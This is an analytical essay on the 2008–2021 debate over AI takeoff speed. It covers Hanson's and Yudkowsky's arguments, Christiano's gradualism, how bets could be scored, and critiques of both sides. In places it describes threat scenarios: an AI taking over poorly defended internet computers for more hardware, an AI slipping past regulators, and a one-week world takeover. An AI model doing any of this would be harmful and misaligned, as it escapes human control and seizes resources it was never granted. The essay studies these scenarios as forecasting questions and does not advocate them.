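# Near-term predictions and bets in the debate over AI takeoff, 2008 to 2021

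## The two camps and what a bet between them has to do

AI *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Since 2008 a small group of forecasters has argued about how that period will go. Some expect a *gradual takeoff* (also called slow or soft), in which AI visibly speeds up the whole economy for years before it becomes overwhelming. Others expect a *hard takeoff*, or "foom", which would take weeks or at most a few years, fast enough that one project may outgrow the rest of the world. The two sides have looked several times for nearer events they disagree about, so that they could bet on them. They have made very few bets, and the best known is about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

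The answer affects how people should prepare. As Scott Alexander (2022) explains in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a gradual takeoff leaves time to test weaker systems and win governments' support, which favours work on policy. In a sudden takeoff, most people would still think transformative AI was thirty years away when it arrived, and researchers would need to have the technical safety work ready without trial and error.

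### The people and the rounds

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who studies long-run growth. Eliezer Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later took over the gradualist side from Hanson, though Alexander reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Ajeya Cotra, who joined the argument in 2021, wrote the *Biological Anchors* report, which uses estimates of how much computing power transformative AI might need to forecast when it will arrive.

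In this report, Hanson and Christiano make up the trend-extrapolation camp, which forecasts takeoff mainly from past growth and technology trends. Yudkowsky represents the causal-model camp, which forecasts it mainly from an account of how minds improve themselves. These labels are rough, since Christiano also argues from the mechanics of research and Yudkowsky often cites history.

The main rounds were these:

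- **Late 2008:** Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias*; MIRI collected the posts as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.
- **June 2011:** The two debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, according to the forum LessWrong.
- **October 2017:** Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, claimed DeepMind's new Go program as evidence for his side, and Hanson replied.
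- **February 2018:** Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, restated and extended the gradualist case.
- **Late 2021:** MIRI published chat transcripts in which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), and then Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, argued about takeoff and looked for bets.

### Two pictures of takeoff

Hanson starts from growth statistics. He sees long stretches of steady growth broken by four rare jumps to a faster mode: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million, farming about 10,000 and industry about 200. Extrapolating from these in the 2008 debate, he expected a fifth transition that would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling in somewhere between a week and a month. He guessed that computer emulations of human brains would come before hand-coded AI. He expected the growth to come from many small improvements spread over many firms. Most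 tools, he argued, need thousands of minor insights from a large community of builders and users, and a small team with a few big ideas can't supply them.

Yudkowsky objected that this model of the economy treats minds as closed boxes. They get cheaper and more numerous, but nobody makes one bigger or redesigns it. He thought that more minds could not substitute for a better one, just as four chimpanzees do not add up to one human. Hanson answered that any model of minds usable for forecasting world trends must leave out detail. Yudkowsky wanted to start with what happens inside a mind. Natural selection built the human brain, and human brains built science and industry, but people have not yet redesigned the brain, so it has stayed nearly the same while its products accumulated. In his view, an AI that redesigns itself would change this, because the mind making the improvements would itself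 improve.

He illustrated the effect with a wheelbarrow. If a labourer pushes it at constant speed, $dx/dt = c$, the distance it covers grows linearly. If its speed is proportional to the distance already covered, $dx/dt = kx$, the distance grows exponentially. Feeding an AI's output back into its own ability to improve is supposed to accelerate progress in a similar way, but only once the AI passes some threshold of ability. Until then it improves itself too little to matter, and the curve of progress stays flat before rising steeply.

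In 2021 Yudkowsky compared that threshold to the one in a nuclear pile. A neutron population multiplied by 0.999 in each generation shrinks about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations, while one multiplied by 1.001 grows about 22,000-fold, so a tiny change in the pile's design determines which happens. He therefore did not expect the economy to give much warning. In his exchange with Christiano he described a world whose economy grows at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly dies. In that world, useful AI may exist earlier, but regulators and slow-moving companies keep most of its effects out of the growth figures, and an AI able to get past them no longer needs anyone's approval.

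Christiano agrees that AI will improve AI and that the process eventually runs away. But he expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it, and because mediocre help is worth money, people will build it and use it. He imagined AI making the entire field of AI research twice as fast, then perhaps doubling its speed again after six months, and again after three. If the first doubling takes twelve months, then 12 + 6 + 3 + … adds up to 24, so this "slow" takeoff would also end in an explosion, after about two years of acceleration. He also argued against anything much more abrupt. If some system could go foom in a day, then a system that could do it in a month would have existed years earlier and would have gone first.

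Yudkowsky and Christiano both accept that every invention has precursors, but they disagree about how much a precursor accomplishes. Yudkowsky thinks that a system with 95% of the technology can easily have far less than 10% of the impact. His favourite example is the chimpanzee, which has most of the human brain's machinery but can't build spaceships. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could release a lot of unused potential. He expects firms building AI to find such gains early because they will be selecting for usefulness from the start. Yudkowsky answers that a small change to an ape still produced something far more general, whatever evolution was selecting for.

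These two points seem compatible. The human case is good evidence that a modest change to a design can make it much more general. It is much weaker evidence that engineers looking for exactly that kind of gain would miss it until late, which is roughly what Yudkowsky's version of a hard takeoff requires.

### Speed and locality

Asking whether takeoff will be fast or slow conflates how quickly AI advances with whether one project or the whole economy drives the advance. Hanson forecast an economy that doubles every month, which is fast by any ordinary standard, since world output now takes about 25 years to double by Alexander's figure. His main disagreement with Yudkowsky was over locality. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and he took Yudkowsky to put it at over 10%. Yudkowsky described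 the disagreement in much the same way in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, where he contrasted the "local hard takeoff" that he predicted with Hanson's "nonlocal economic acceleration".

The opposite combination is also possible, where one firm is well ahead in an industry that improves smoothly. In 2021 Yudkowsky gave the example of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which he thought had an advantage over its rivals even though everyone could see the road map.

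The two original debaters, Hanson and Yudkowsky, agreed on much of what makes a takeoff local. Hanson listed factors that spread competitors apart or hold them together. A winner pulls further ahead when rivals start with unequal resources, when early wins bring later ones, or when quality depends on a few crucial design choices. The field stays closer together when information leaks and when firms need one another's products. He thought farming and industry had produced less dominant winners than the origin of life did mainly because information had come to leak more easily. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement. His case depends mostly on this factor, because if the loop is fast enough, a small lead can grow before rivals have time to copy the leader.

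Christiano thinks the speed and locality of takeoff are linked because both depend on how much has been invested. A team can jump far ahead in an area where others have spent little, which is how he explains DeepMind's success at Go, where a large laboratory entered a field in which individual programmers had been setting the record. He expects no area to be so neglected near the end, because by then investment in AI will run to trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky doubts that the money will go to the right area. He says the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first atomic pile were odd prototypes on the margins of much larger fields. *Takeoff speeds* had combined both questions in its definitions, using "fast" for a breakthrough within a small group and "slow" for a continuous, widely distributed acceleration. The combined claim is awkward to score because a laboratory's long lead is evidence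 about locality, a sudden jump in ability is evidence about speed, and either can occur without the other.

### What a bet needs

A *checkable prediction* is a statement made in advance, with a date and a *resolution rule*, which is an agreed procedure for deciding whether it came true. "AI will become useful in many industries by small steps" has neither. "World output will grow by at least 10% in some calendar year before 2035" has a date but no resolution rule. Christiano proposed a 10% year as a possible sign of gradual takeoff, and Yudkowsky pointed out that output can also rise 10% when the world is merely recovering from a pandemic. To decide who won such a bet, the bettors would have to agree beforehand whose figures count and how to treat rebounds.

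The predictions have to be stated in advance. Yudkowsky observed in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* that whichever takeoff happens, people will be able to say afterwards that it resembled some precedent, the origin of life in one case and the invention of agriculture in the other. Christiano made the same point against Yudkowsky, arguing that anyone who wants to say that events surprised the other side must first have said what he himself expected. Christiano also applied this standard to himself. When he described what the record of computer Go would probably show, he added that he already knew enough about the outcome to deserve little credit.

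Even a checkable prediction is no use for a bet if both sides agree about it. Suppose A gives some event a 30% chance and B gives it 60%. They can trade a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens. The ticket is worth 30 cents to A and 60 cents to B, so A is glad to sell and B to buy at any price in between. At 45 cents, each expects to gain 15 cents (leaving aside any dislike of risk).

An onlooker can also compare the two forecasters' views using the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave to it. If the event happens, the ratio is 0.60/0.30 = 2 in favour of B, so an onlooker who began with even odds on whose view was right should now think B's twice as likely as A's. If it doesn't happen, the ratio is 0.70/0.40 = 1.75 in favour of A.

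Each doubling of this ratio is a *bit of credit*. B gains one bit by winning, and A gains about 0.8. If B's 60% is the correct probability, B can expect to gain only about 0.28 bits per question, because A will sometimes win. B would then need around fifteen independent questions of this kind to expect a lead of 16 to 1, or four bits.

If A and B both give an event a 50% chance, no odds would make both of them want to bet on it, and the likelihood ratio is 1 whatever happens, so the outcome can't favor either view. A may be certain that the world economy will boom for a decade before AI overtakes people, and B may be equally certain that it won't, but they can't test that disagreement with a five-year bet if they expect the same things from the next five years.

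Hanson used bits in a slightly different sense in 2008, to measure a single forecaster's surprise. He gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that his series of growth modes would not continue roughly as before, and said that a break would therefore be "only one or two bits of surprise" for him. Credit depends on how surprised two forecasters are relative to each other, so an event that surprises them equally gives neither any credit over the other.

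The 2008 probabilities for a sudden, solitary superintelligence are a poor basis for a bet, although they differ widely. Treated as exactly 1% for Hanson and 10% for Yudkowsky, they would give Yudkowsky a gain of a factor of 10, or 3.3 bits, if the event happened, and Hanson a gain of 0.99/0.90, which is 1.1, or about 0.14 bits, if it never did. But the claim has no date, so no one could ever declare that the event will never happen. If it did happen, that would move opinion most, but Yudkowsky would probably be dead afterward.

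So both sides must also be able to collect on the bet. This was the obstacle when Christiano suggested betting on whether there would be a year of 10% growth before the end of the world. He could win in any year that the growth appeared. Yudkowsky could win only if the world ended without it, since until then the growth could still come in a later year. Christiano told him "you don't get to win until doom" and thought that, before settling any terms, they should find a way for Yudkowsky to earn credit sooner.

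The money is easier to settle than the credit for being right. The optimist can pay at the start, and the pessimist can pay back more if the world still exists on an agreed date. For the credit to matter, onlookers have to see who was right while they can still use that knowledge. A deadline helps. If no year of 10% growth comes before 2030, for example, Yudkowsky wins on that date and everyone can see it. But the bet then covers only the years before 2030, and if Christiano also thinks such growth is unlikely that soon, there may be no odds that both would accept.

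## Hanson's demand in 2008 that theories be tested on familiar cases

In 2008 Hanson wanted Yudkowsky's theory tested on something nearer than the takeoff itself, though he did not ask for a bet. He set out his standard on 3 December in a short post, *Test Near, Apply Far*, which appears in his and Yudkowsky's book of the debate.

Hanson began by observing that new theories are "way too easy" to invent. There are countless ways to divide up the world, and most give no useful insight. He argued that people have to find the useful ones by trying them on matters they already know a lot about. The far future is the wrong place to try out a new theory because people know little about it, so they should rely there on ideas that have already worked on familiar cases.

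Hanson's main example was the prediction market, where many people trade tickets on an event and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. Companies often asked him whether such markets could forecast the distant future. He said they could, but that anyone who doubted the markets should test them on other topics, ones that yield many similar forecasts in a short time and are also being forecast by some other method. A market on the state of the world in 2050 would produce only one result, and not until that year. A firm could, for instance, run a weekly market on whether a project will finish on time and ask the project's manager the same question. After a year it could compare about fifty pairs of forecasts with what happened.

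Hanson had been making this complaint about Yudkowsky for two weeks. Yudkowsky reasoned about takeoff with a concept of "optimization", roughly a process's power to find rare designs that meet some goal. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had devised such concepts himself and that no wider community had adopted them or tried them on varied cases. Hanson took his own concepts from the economics of growth, where he said thousands of researchers had spent decades checking them.

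### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson applied this standard in mid-November, before he stated it. He imagined a company, UberTool, that had found a set of tools useful for improving one another, so that tool A helped people improve tool B, B helped with C, and C helped with A. Such loops are common, and Hanson thought that the bursts of progress they produce usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool planned to spend millions driving its loop and to keep the main improvements to itself until its costs were low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade a venture capitalist that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

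The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to augment their intellect. In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals a working system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. For years his team built tools to help it build better tools. Hanson acknowledged that Engelbart never suggested this would let him take over the world, but Engelbart had about as good a start on an UberTool plan as anyone could hope for.

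Engelbart's team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving its tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because his small team would still have lacked many minor insights. In *Friendly Teams* (2008), Hanson wrote that he could not recall any small team suddenly gaining power by the UberTool route. He asked why the same story should seem reasonable when the team consists of one or more AI minds.

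One failure is weak evidence by itself. Suppose a believer in sudden takeoff would have given Engelbart a 5% chance of outpacing the rest of the world, and Hanson would have given him no chance. The failure would then favor Hanson's view by only about 0.07 bits, since the believer also thought failure was 95% likely. Engelbart's failure is strong evidence against Yudkowsky's theory only if the theory implies that Engelbart should have succeeded.

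Yudkowsky argued that it implies the opposite. His reply, *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*, uses an analogy with $k$, the factor by which neutrons multiply in a nuclear pile. For tools, $k$ is roughly how much further improvement each improvement brings about, and the gains build on themselves only if $k$ is above 1. His example of a low $k$ was an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. If run on its own code, it might become 50% faster, but it would be no better at finding further improvements, so the process would stop there.

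Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's tools resembled the compiler, and gave some illustrative numbers. If Engelbart expected easy cutting and pasting to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of writing is struggling with the typewriter, the real gain would be 2%, because most of the work happens in parts of the brain that a word processor doesn't help. A small team also gets most of its technology from outside. If it creates only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by 0.5%. Yudkowsky also imagined a 50% boost that led to a further 10% and then 1%. Compounded, these would make the team about 1.67 times as productive (1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01), and it would still lose to a world with a thousand times as many brains.

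Hanson found the low estimates hard to believe. He asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that modern computers made an office worker only 10% more productive than the tools of 1950, even at the task of making better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that he was counting only the gains people could reinvest in making still better tools. He doubted that computer science would be terribly far behind if nobody had invented the mouse, but neither he nor Hanson offered a measurement.

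Hanson also asked why Yudkowsky reserved the word "recursive" for changes to the design of minds, when better transport also creates a new feedback loop. It lets people trade over larger areas, which supports more specialised trades, including transport makers, who improve transport further. For Yudkowsky, a process becomes recursive when its final product starts to redesign a step near the beginning of the chain, as when minds take over from evolution in designing minds.

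Under this definition, Engelbart is not a counterexample to his model, because the model never predicted that a tool that leaves the user's brain unchanged would take off. The definition also makes the model much harder to test on familiar cases. It excluded every tool, company and economy known in 2008, so their failure to take off could not count against him. The precedents he offered for a takeover, the origin of life and the human brain, had each happened once. But people could have checked one consequence of his explanation at the time. If he was right about Engelbart, better software should give programmers a series of one-off gains that do not grow from one round to the next.

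### Whether anyone could have foreseen humans

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Test Near, Apply Far*. He asked how Hanson would have handled the arrival of human intelligence using only theories testable before humans existed. He also asked whether someone following Hanson's rule could have made money from the financial crisis of 2008, as some investors had.

Hanson addressed only the question about humans. He said it was very hard to know what other evidence would have been "near" for imaginary creatures who knew the history of life up to that point. He granted that some of them might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job.

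This concedes less than it may seem to, because Hanson's rule is about which theories to trust, and an untested theory can still be true. A creature that dreamed up a story about apes and rockets would have been right, but it could not have told that story from the many wrong ones it might have dreamed up. In his own history of life, *The First World Takeover*, Yudkowsky argued that nobody could have foreseen the first self-copying molecule by extending earlier trends, and that an observer would have had to model the causes in detail. He did not claim that he would have managed it himself. If takeoff is the same kind of event, though, people who follow Hanson's rule may get no warning of it.

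Yudkowsky suggested a way to reason about unprecedented things. Someone could predict that Socrates will die of hemlock from the deaths of other people who drank it, or from knowing what its poison does to the junction between nerve and muscle. Only the second method would work on a poison that nobody has drunk, and it works because the parts are familiar even though the whole is new. Hanson's rule seems to allow this, since researchers would test the claims about the parts on familiar cases before combining them to predict unfamiliar ones.

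In 2008, some of the claims that needed testing were poorly supported. Yudkowsky's case for a steep rise depended partly on the claim that natural selection had not run into diminishing returns as it enlarged brains. He noted that a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, not a thousand times, and that selection on the relevant genes had not been thousands of times stronger. Hanson asked whether any existing research had found this absence of diminishing returns. He thought the result would be publishable if Yudkowsky could establish it, but that a factor of four was far from enough.

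### Three readings of Moore's law

The next day, in *Underconstrained Abstractions*, Yudkowsky argued that past data can fit several theories that disagree about the future. One of his examples came from economics. Some growth models treat new ideas as combinations of old ones, so that $N$ ideas taken three at a time give

$$\binom{N}{3} = \frac{N!}{3!\,(N-3)!}$$

possible new ones. A hundred ideas give 161,700 combinations, and a thousand give about 166 million. But the models then use only the fact that there are more ideas than people to explore them. Any other formula with a large surplus of ideas would fit the same growth figures, so the fit is no evidence that ideas really arise in this way.

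He made the same point about Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which he took to happen about every eighteen months. It may describe how chips improve with the passing of the years. It may instead describe what chipmakers get for investment that grows even faster than chip power, in which case the returns are diminishing. Or it may show what human researchers achieve by thinking about chips at the speed of human brains. Up to 2008 the years passed, investment rose and researchers kept thinking at the same speed, so the record fitted all of these readings. They come apart only when one of the causes changes and the others don't:

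| What drives chip progress | Next doubling if investment stops growing | Next doubling if researchers think 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Passing time | 18 months | 18 months |
| Investment | Longer than 18 months | 18 months, if investment stays on its old path |
| Researchers' thinking | 18 months | About five and a half days |

Yudkowsky was interested in the bottom right-hand corner. Suppose the researchers are programs, and each new generation of chips doubles their speed. If thinking is all that matters, the doublings take 18 months, then 9, then 4.5, and the endless series fits into three years. Factories and the laws of physics would interrupt the series at some point, but the record of Moore's law doesn't show where.

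Hanson still thought growth economics was useful. He said he had asked only that people vet theories, while Yudkowsky kept talking about "verifying" them, which is a very high standard. Hundreds of researchers had worked full-time for decades on the ideas Hanson used, testing them against data and against one another. Yudkowsky's ideas had not been tested this way, and Hanson saw no reason to trust them just because their subject was far from anything familiar.

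Yudkowsky then asked him to apply the standard to a hypothetical case in which computers could already run a human-level researcher in real time by 1970. He asked whether Moore's law would have continued as it did, and which vetted theory would give the answer. Hanson pointed to his unpublished 1998 paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which he called an early and crude attempt. The paper used "learning by doing", one of the simplest standard growth models, in which productivity rises with practice.

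Yudkowsky objected that the paper never considered minds faster than human ones. In his reading, it treated Moore's law as an outside process that makes computer workers cheaper. He asked how many new assumptions a modeller may add to a standard equation before the result becomes an unvetted theory. Hanson answered that the simplest economic models use a single quantity of labour, which already combines the number of workers, their hours, their training and how fast they think.

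Yudkowsky disputed that researchers' speed and numbers were interchangeable. He argued that nine women can't have a baby in one month, and that software managers know adding people to a project is a poor substitute for time. With computers a hundred times faster, a laboratory could run the same researchers at a hundred times the speed, run a hundred times as many, or combine the two. It would choose whichever worked best, so the effect should be at least as strong as that of running the same researchers a hundred times faster. Hanson allowed that a model might treat speed differently in the research sector.

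Yudkowsky seems to have had the stronger argument in this exchange. Economists had long used learning by doing to describe human economies, but Hanson needed it to apply to an economy of computer workers, and nobody had tested it there. Still, part of Hanson's model had a track record, and no part of Yudkowsky's did. By the end they were arguing over how much of a theory may be untested, and neither had a rule for deciding that.

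### What Hanson was asking for

A theory can earn trust by fitting the past, by working on similar present cases, or by making dated forecasts that come true. These are different tests. For example, all the readings of Moore's law fit the past, but a study of industries in which investment had stalled might have distinguished the investment reading from the others, using evidence available in 2008. Nobody could have tested the reading based on researchers' thinking so directly, because researchers had not yet become much faster.

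In the December posts, Hanson asked mainly that theories fit the past and succeed on similar present cases. Engelbart was one such present case, and Hanson's next example, in *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans*, was another. He imagined a start-up that surveys many models of demand for its product and finds that nearly all fall into two groups. In the slow group it loses most of a million-dollar investment, and in the fast group it earns billions. Even a 0.1% chance of the fast group then looks worth taking, since 0.1% of five billion dollars is five million. Hanson objected that very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions, whatever share of the models produce such returns. Yudkowsky answered that Microsoft and Google exist, so no general law forbids such growth. Hanson agreed that some things grow explosively, but argued that finding a model of explosive growth is little evidence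 that it will happen.

Hanson mentioned dated forecasts only in his advice on prediction markets, where he wanted them to test the forecasting method. He didn't ask Yudkowsky to name a year or a quantity. Yudkowsky published a list of outcomes that his theory ruled out on the same day as *Test Near, Apply Far*, but it included no dates.

Nobody offered a wager in the original thread under that post or in the one under Yudkowsky's reply about Engelbart. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky offered one in the comments they print beneath the UberTool and Moore's law posts. The nearest thing to an offer had come in November, when Yudkowsky said of anyone who simply extended the Moore's law graph from 2008 to 2015, "I wouldn't bet against you". He expected the trend to break only after faster minds took over the research, so he and the extrapolators had little to bet on for the years before that.

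A reader who ran a prediction market said in the December thread that he had never gone more than 24 months ahead, because it was hard to choose a benchmark that would stay valid and to keep traders interested for so long. Another reader pointed out that people were already trading oil for delivery in December 2017, at $85 a barrel. The oil traders had an agreed unit and date, but neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had yet proposed anything comparable for AI.

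## What Yudkowsky's qualitative model said would and would not happen

In *Hard Takeoff*, on 2 December 2008, Yudkowsky explained why he expected a sudden takeoff and why he would not put numbers on it. The next day, when Hanson posted *Test Near, Apply Far*, Yudkowsky listed the outcomes his theory allowed and those it ruled out. These lists are the closest he came in the 2008 debate to saying what would prove him wrong.

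### Why he would not draw a curve

*Hard Takeoff* describes several ways an AI's ability could jump. A few last changes to its design might make it far more powerful, as may have happened between chimpanzees and humans. It might also acquire much more hardware. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that would need fifty years on a thousand processors to make the improvements it already has in mind, but that then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times faster at improving itself, the fifty years would shrink to five. He expected another jump once the AI could do AI theory, meaning it could rewrite the field's standard textbook as well as its own code.

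In a later post he said that any one of his reasons could be enough for a hard takeoff. This makes his conclusion more probable but harder to refute, because evidence against one reason doesn't rule out the others.

Yudkowsky did not think anyone could calculate the path AI development would take. He expected bottlenecks and windfalls along the way, and he thought an AI that improves itself would amplify "even small roughnesses in the trajectory". So he said he would "stick to qualitative predictions".

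A simple model, not Yudkowsky's, shows how bad the problem is. Suppose an AI's ability $y$ starts at 1 and grows according to $dy/dt = y^a$, with time in years. The exponent $a$ measures how strongly ability feeds back into further improvement.

| Exponent $a$ | Ability after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 58 | 1,024 |
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 148 | 22,026 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | Infinite |

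After one year the three curves are so close that ordinary measurement error could hide the difference. By the tenth year one of them has gone to infinity (in practice, to whatever limit physics sets). Because such small early differences lead to such different outcomes, Yudkowsky seems right that nobody could have forecast the curve in 2008. This also makes his theory hard to check early, since early growth is weak evidence of which curve the world is on.

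### Permitted and forbidden outcomes

In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky described three ways that advanced AI could arrive. He most feared that programmers with only a partial understanding of intelligence would build a mind that thinks less well than they do but much faster. It would improve itself to the level of a very smart human, work out how intelligence operates, and then far surpass human ability.

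Alternatively, programmers might build a mind that does many tasks well but can't usefully redesign itself. They could improve it fairly smoothly up to average human ability. Yudkowsky added that such a system would have to be using huge amounts of hardware already, or gain little from more, since otherwise a hundredfold increase in hardware might trigger a takeoff. He thought this scenario less likely, and said it would count against him "to some degree". He hoped that programmers with deep insight would instead build an AI that changes itself only in ways they can prove safe.

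He also said that a self-modifying AI would not climb from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stop, because he believed ability rises very steeply around that level. In his view, an AI that relies on its programmers for progress would not become mildly superhuman and keep improving smoothly without ever understanding its own workings.

Yudkowsky also ruled out the future he thought Hanson expected, in which many specialised AIs each have good common sense in one field, but none does everything a person can. These AIs trade knowledge and skills, and the whole economy takes off together. Yudkowsky warned that he might be attacking a straw man, since he and Hanson had not understood each other well so far.

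People could check these outcomes at very different times:

| Outcome | Yudkowsky's verdict | When people could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, shallow AI improves itself to superintelligence | Allowed, most feared | At the threshold, as self-improvement speeds up |
| Programmers push AI smoothly to average human ability | Allowed, somewhat against him | Years before takeoff |
| Programmers with deep insight build a provably safe self-improver | Allowed, hoped for | The theory perhaps years before; the takeoff only as it happens |
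| Self-improving AI reaches the level of a very smart human and stops | Ruled out | At the threshold, after a wait he did not specify |
| AI passes human level and keeps improving smoothly | Ruled out | Only once AI is past human level |
| Specialised AIs trade skills and take off together | Ruled out | Specialisation and trade years before; the shared takeoff only afterwards |

Yudkowsky's model therefore allowed most of what people could see in advance. Years of steady progress by human researchers would fit the path he allowed up to average human ability, but would also fit the start of the smooth rise he ruled out. Such progress should count somewhat against his model, but he never said how much. If he had given it a 20% chance and a gradualist had given it 80%, it would have been two bits of evidence in the gradualist's favor.

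His case against an economy of specialised AIs was easier to refute, because it rested partly on the AI of his own day. He compared an AI with humanlike skill in a single field to a world economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs. A chess computer such as Deep Blue could win by inhuman methods, but he expected an AI able to do biology research to need a whole mind that could learn many other jobs.

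He also pointed out that AI developers in 2008 did not buy ready-made knowledge and plug it into their systems. A chess program might use a database of past games, but it had to learn from them itself. Even two AIs running identical code would each form their own concept of an apple, in a format the other couldn't read. He thought this barrier would also stop AIs from trading improvements to their code, so the gains would stay with whichever AI made them. He allowed exceptions for AIs that one team had built to share with each other, and for very sophisticated ones.

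People could check these claims before a superintelligence existed, and systems from Watson to GPT-4 later provided evidence about them. But Yudkowsky's warning depended only partly on these claims. He argued that even if AIs did learn to trade improvements, humans would still be in danger, because nobody could install the improvements in a biological brain.

### The antiprediction

The lists include no estimate of how long a takeoff should last. Phil Goetz, a reader of *Hard Takeoff*, had already objected that someone who can't make quantitative predictions can't say that a takeoff might last a day but not six months. Yudkowsky answered that astronomers may be unable to predict the exact path of the asteroid Apophis and still know that it must pass through a small "keyhole" in space to hit Earth. He thought that a gradual takeoff had to pass through a keyhole too, because progress would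 either stall or run away unless the returns to self-improvement diminished at just the right rate.

The model above does contain such a keyhole, since only an exponent of exactly 1 gives steady exponential growth. But the exponent determines only the shape of the curve, not how long the growth takes. The table assumes that ability starts out growing at 100% a year. If it starts at 5%, the curve with exponent 1.1 takes 200 years to reach infinity. Another commenter made a similar complaint about the post's equation, $dy/dt = my$, in which no special value of $m$ separates slow growth from fast, and asked why Yudkowsky did not estimate $m$.

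A week later, in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.*, he offered a reason for expecting a short takeoff. He used *antiprediction* to mean a claim that sounds bold only because people pay too much attention to a small part of the possibilities. His example was a man who thought he had a fifty-fifty chance of winning a lottery, because either he would win or he wouldn't. "You won't win" sounds like a confident forecast to this man, but it follows from giving every combination of balls the same chance. Similarly, "aliens won't have a sense of humour" sounds like a specific prediction only to people who have never met a mind without one.

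Yudkowsky applied this to takeoff by counting the operations a computer can do one after another. A 2 GHz processor ticks two billion times a second, so it can perform about

$$2\times10^9 \times 604{,}800 \approx 1.2\times10^{15}$$

serial operations in a week, and about $6.3\times10^{18}$, or nearly $10^{19}$, in a century. He argued that the range between $10^{15}$ and $10^{19}$ is a narrow target. An AI that takes off at all should therefore need either fewer operations than that or more, and so less than a week or more than a century. Any AI that needed more than a century would lose to a faster one. He admitted that this was "a pretty naive version of the timescale story".

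The range from a week to a century looks narrow only on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase counts equally. A century is about 5,200 times as long as a week, or 3.7 tenfold steps. Yudkowsky compared this with the range from the Planck time, an extremely short interval used in fundamental physics, to the age of the universe, which covers about 61 steps. If a takeoff is equally likely to fall in any of these steps, it has only a 6% chance of lasting between a week and a century. But the same assumption gives it a 56% chance of finishing in less than one processor clock cycle.

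The argument's answer depends almost entirely on the choice of scale and limits, and it is no longer convincing with more sensible limits. An hour to a thousand years is about seven tenfold steps. If each step is equally likely, a takeoff lasting between a week and a century has a probability of more than 50%. That falls to about 10% if each year up to a thousand is equally likely instead, and a takeoff of under a week then has about one chance in 52,000.

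The lottery example works because the machine gives each combination of balls the same chance, but nothing similar makes a takeoff's length equally likely to fall in each order of magnitude. A logarithmic scale is a fair starting point for someone who has no idea how long a process will last, but people know something about how a takeoff would happen. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* pointed out that humans would do all the early work on the AI, perhaps for many years, and that the AI would depend on the human economy for parts for some time after that. Laboratories and factories work over months and years, so a takeoff on that timescale would not be much of a coincidence. Yudkowsky's argument does show that people shouldn't expect a takeoff to last a certain length of time just because that timescale is familiar to them.

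### Hockey sticks and chipmakers

Hanson criticized this reasoning in his hockey-stick post because Yudkowsky, like the start-up in the post, saw few likely outcomes between no growth and explosive growth. Hanson added that few nations or species ever grow a thousandfold, and that the silence of the universe also suggests explosive growth is rare.

Yudkowsky agreed that the vast majority of AIs would not take off, and he thought a good AI design was even harder to create than Microsoft's business plan. But human economies slow down partly because of bad incentives, unwieldy organisations, regulation and taxes, and he didn't expect to find these inside a single mind. Hanson replied that people everywhere use up the easiest improvements first, which is a basic cause of diminishing returns.

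The next day, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky suggested distinguishing strong feedback loops from weak ones by changing a process's output and seeing how much its speed changes. A weak loop yields little more than one-off gains, like those from the optimising compiler.

Yudkowsky imagined engineers at the chipmaker Intel having to work on computers from 1998, or receiving computers from 2018 in sealed boxes. He guessed that the doubling time in Moore's law would barely change, from eighteen months to nineteen in the first case or seventeen in the second. If so, the engineers' use of computers was a weak feedback loop, and its failure to cause an explosion was no evidence that a strong loop would also fail to cause one. He invited anyone from Intel to correct him, and Hanson later wrote that the chip expert Jed Harris seemed to disagree. People in the industry could have judged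 the guess from experience, which makes it one of the more testable claims in the debate.

### How much growth, and how fast

On 10 December, in *What Core Argument?*, Hanson tried to quantify Yudkowsky's claim. He guessed that an AI that went from unimportant to able to take over the world in about a week would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings. That is one doubling every two or three hours. He said the vast majority of AI researchers and growth economists would expect nothing close to this.

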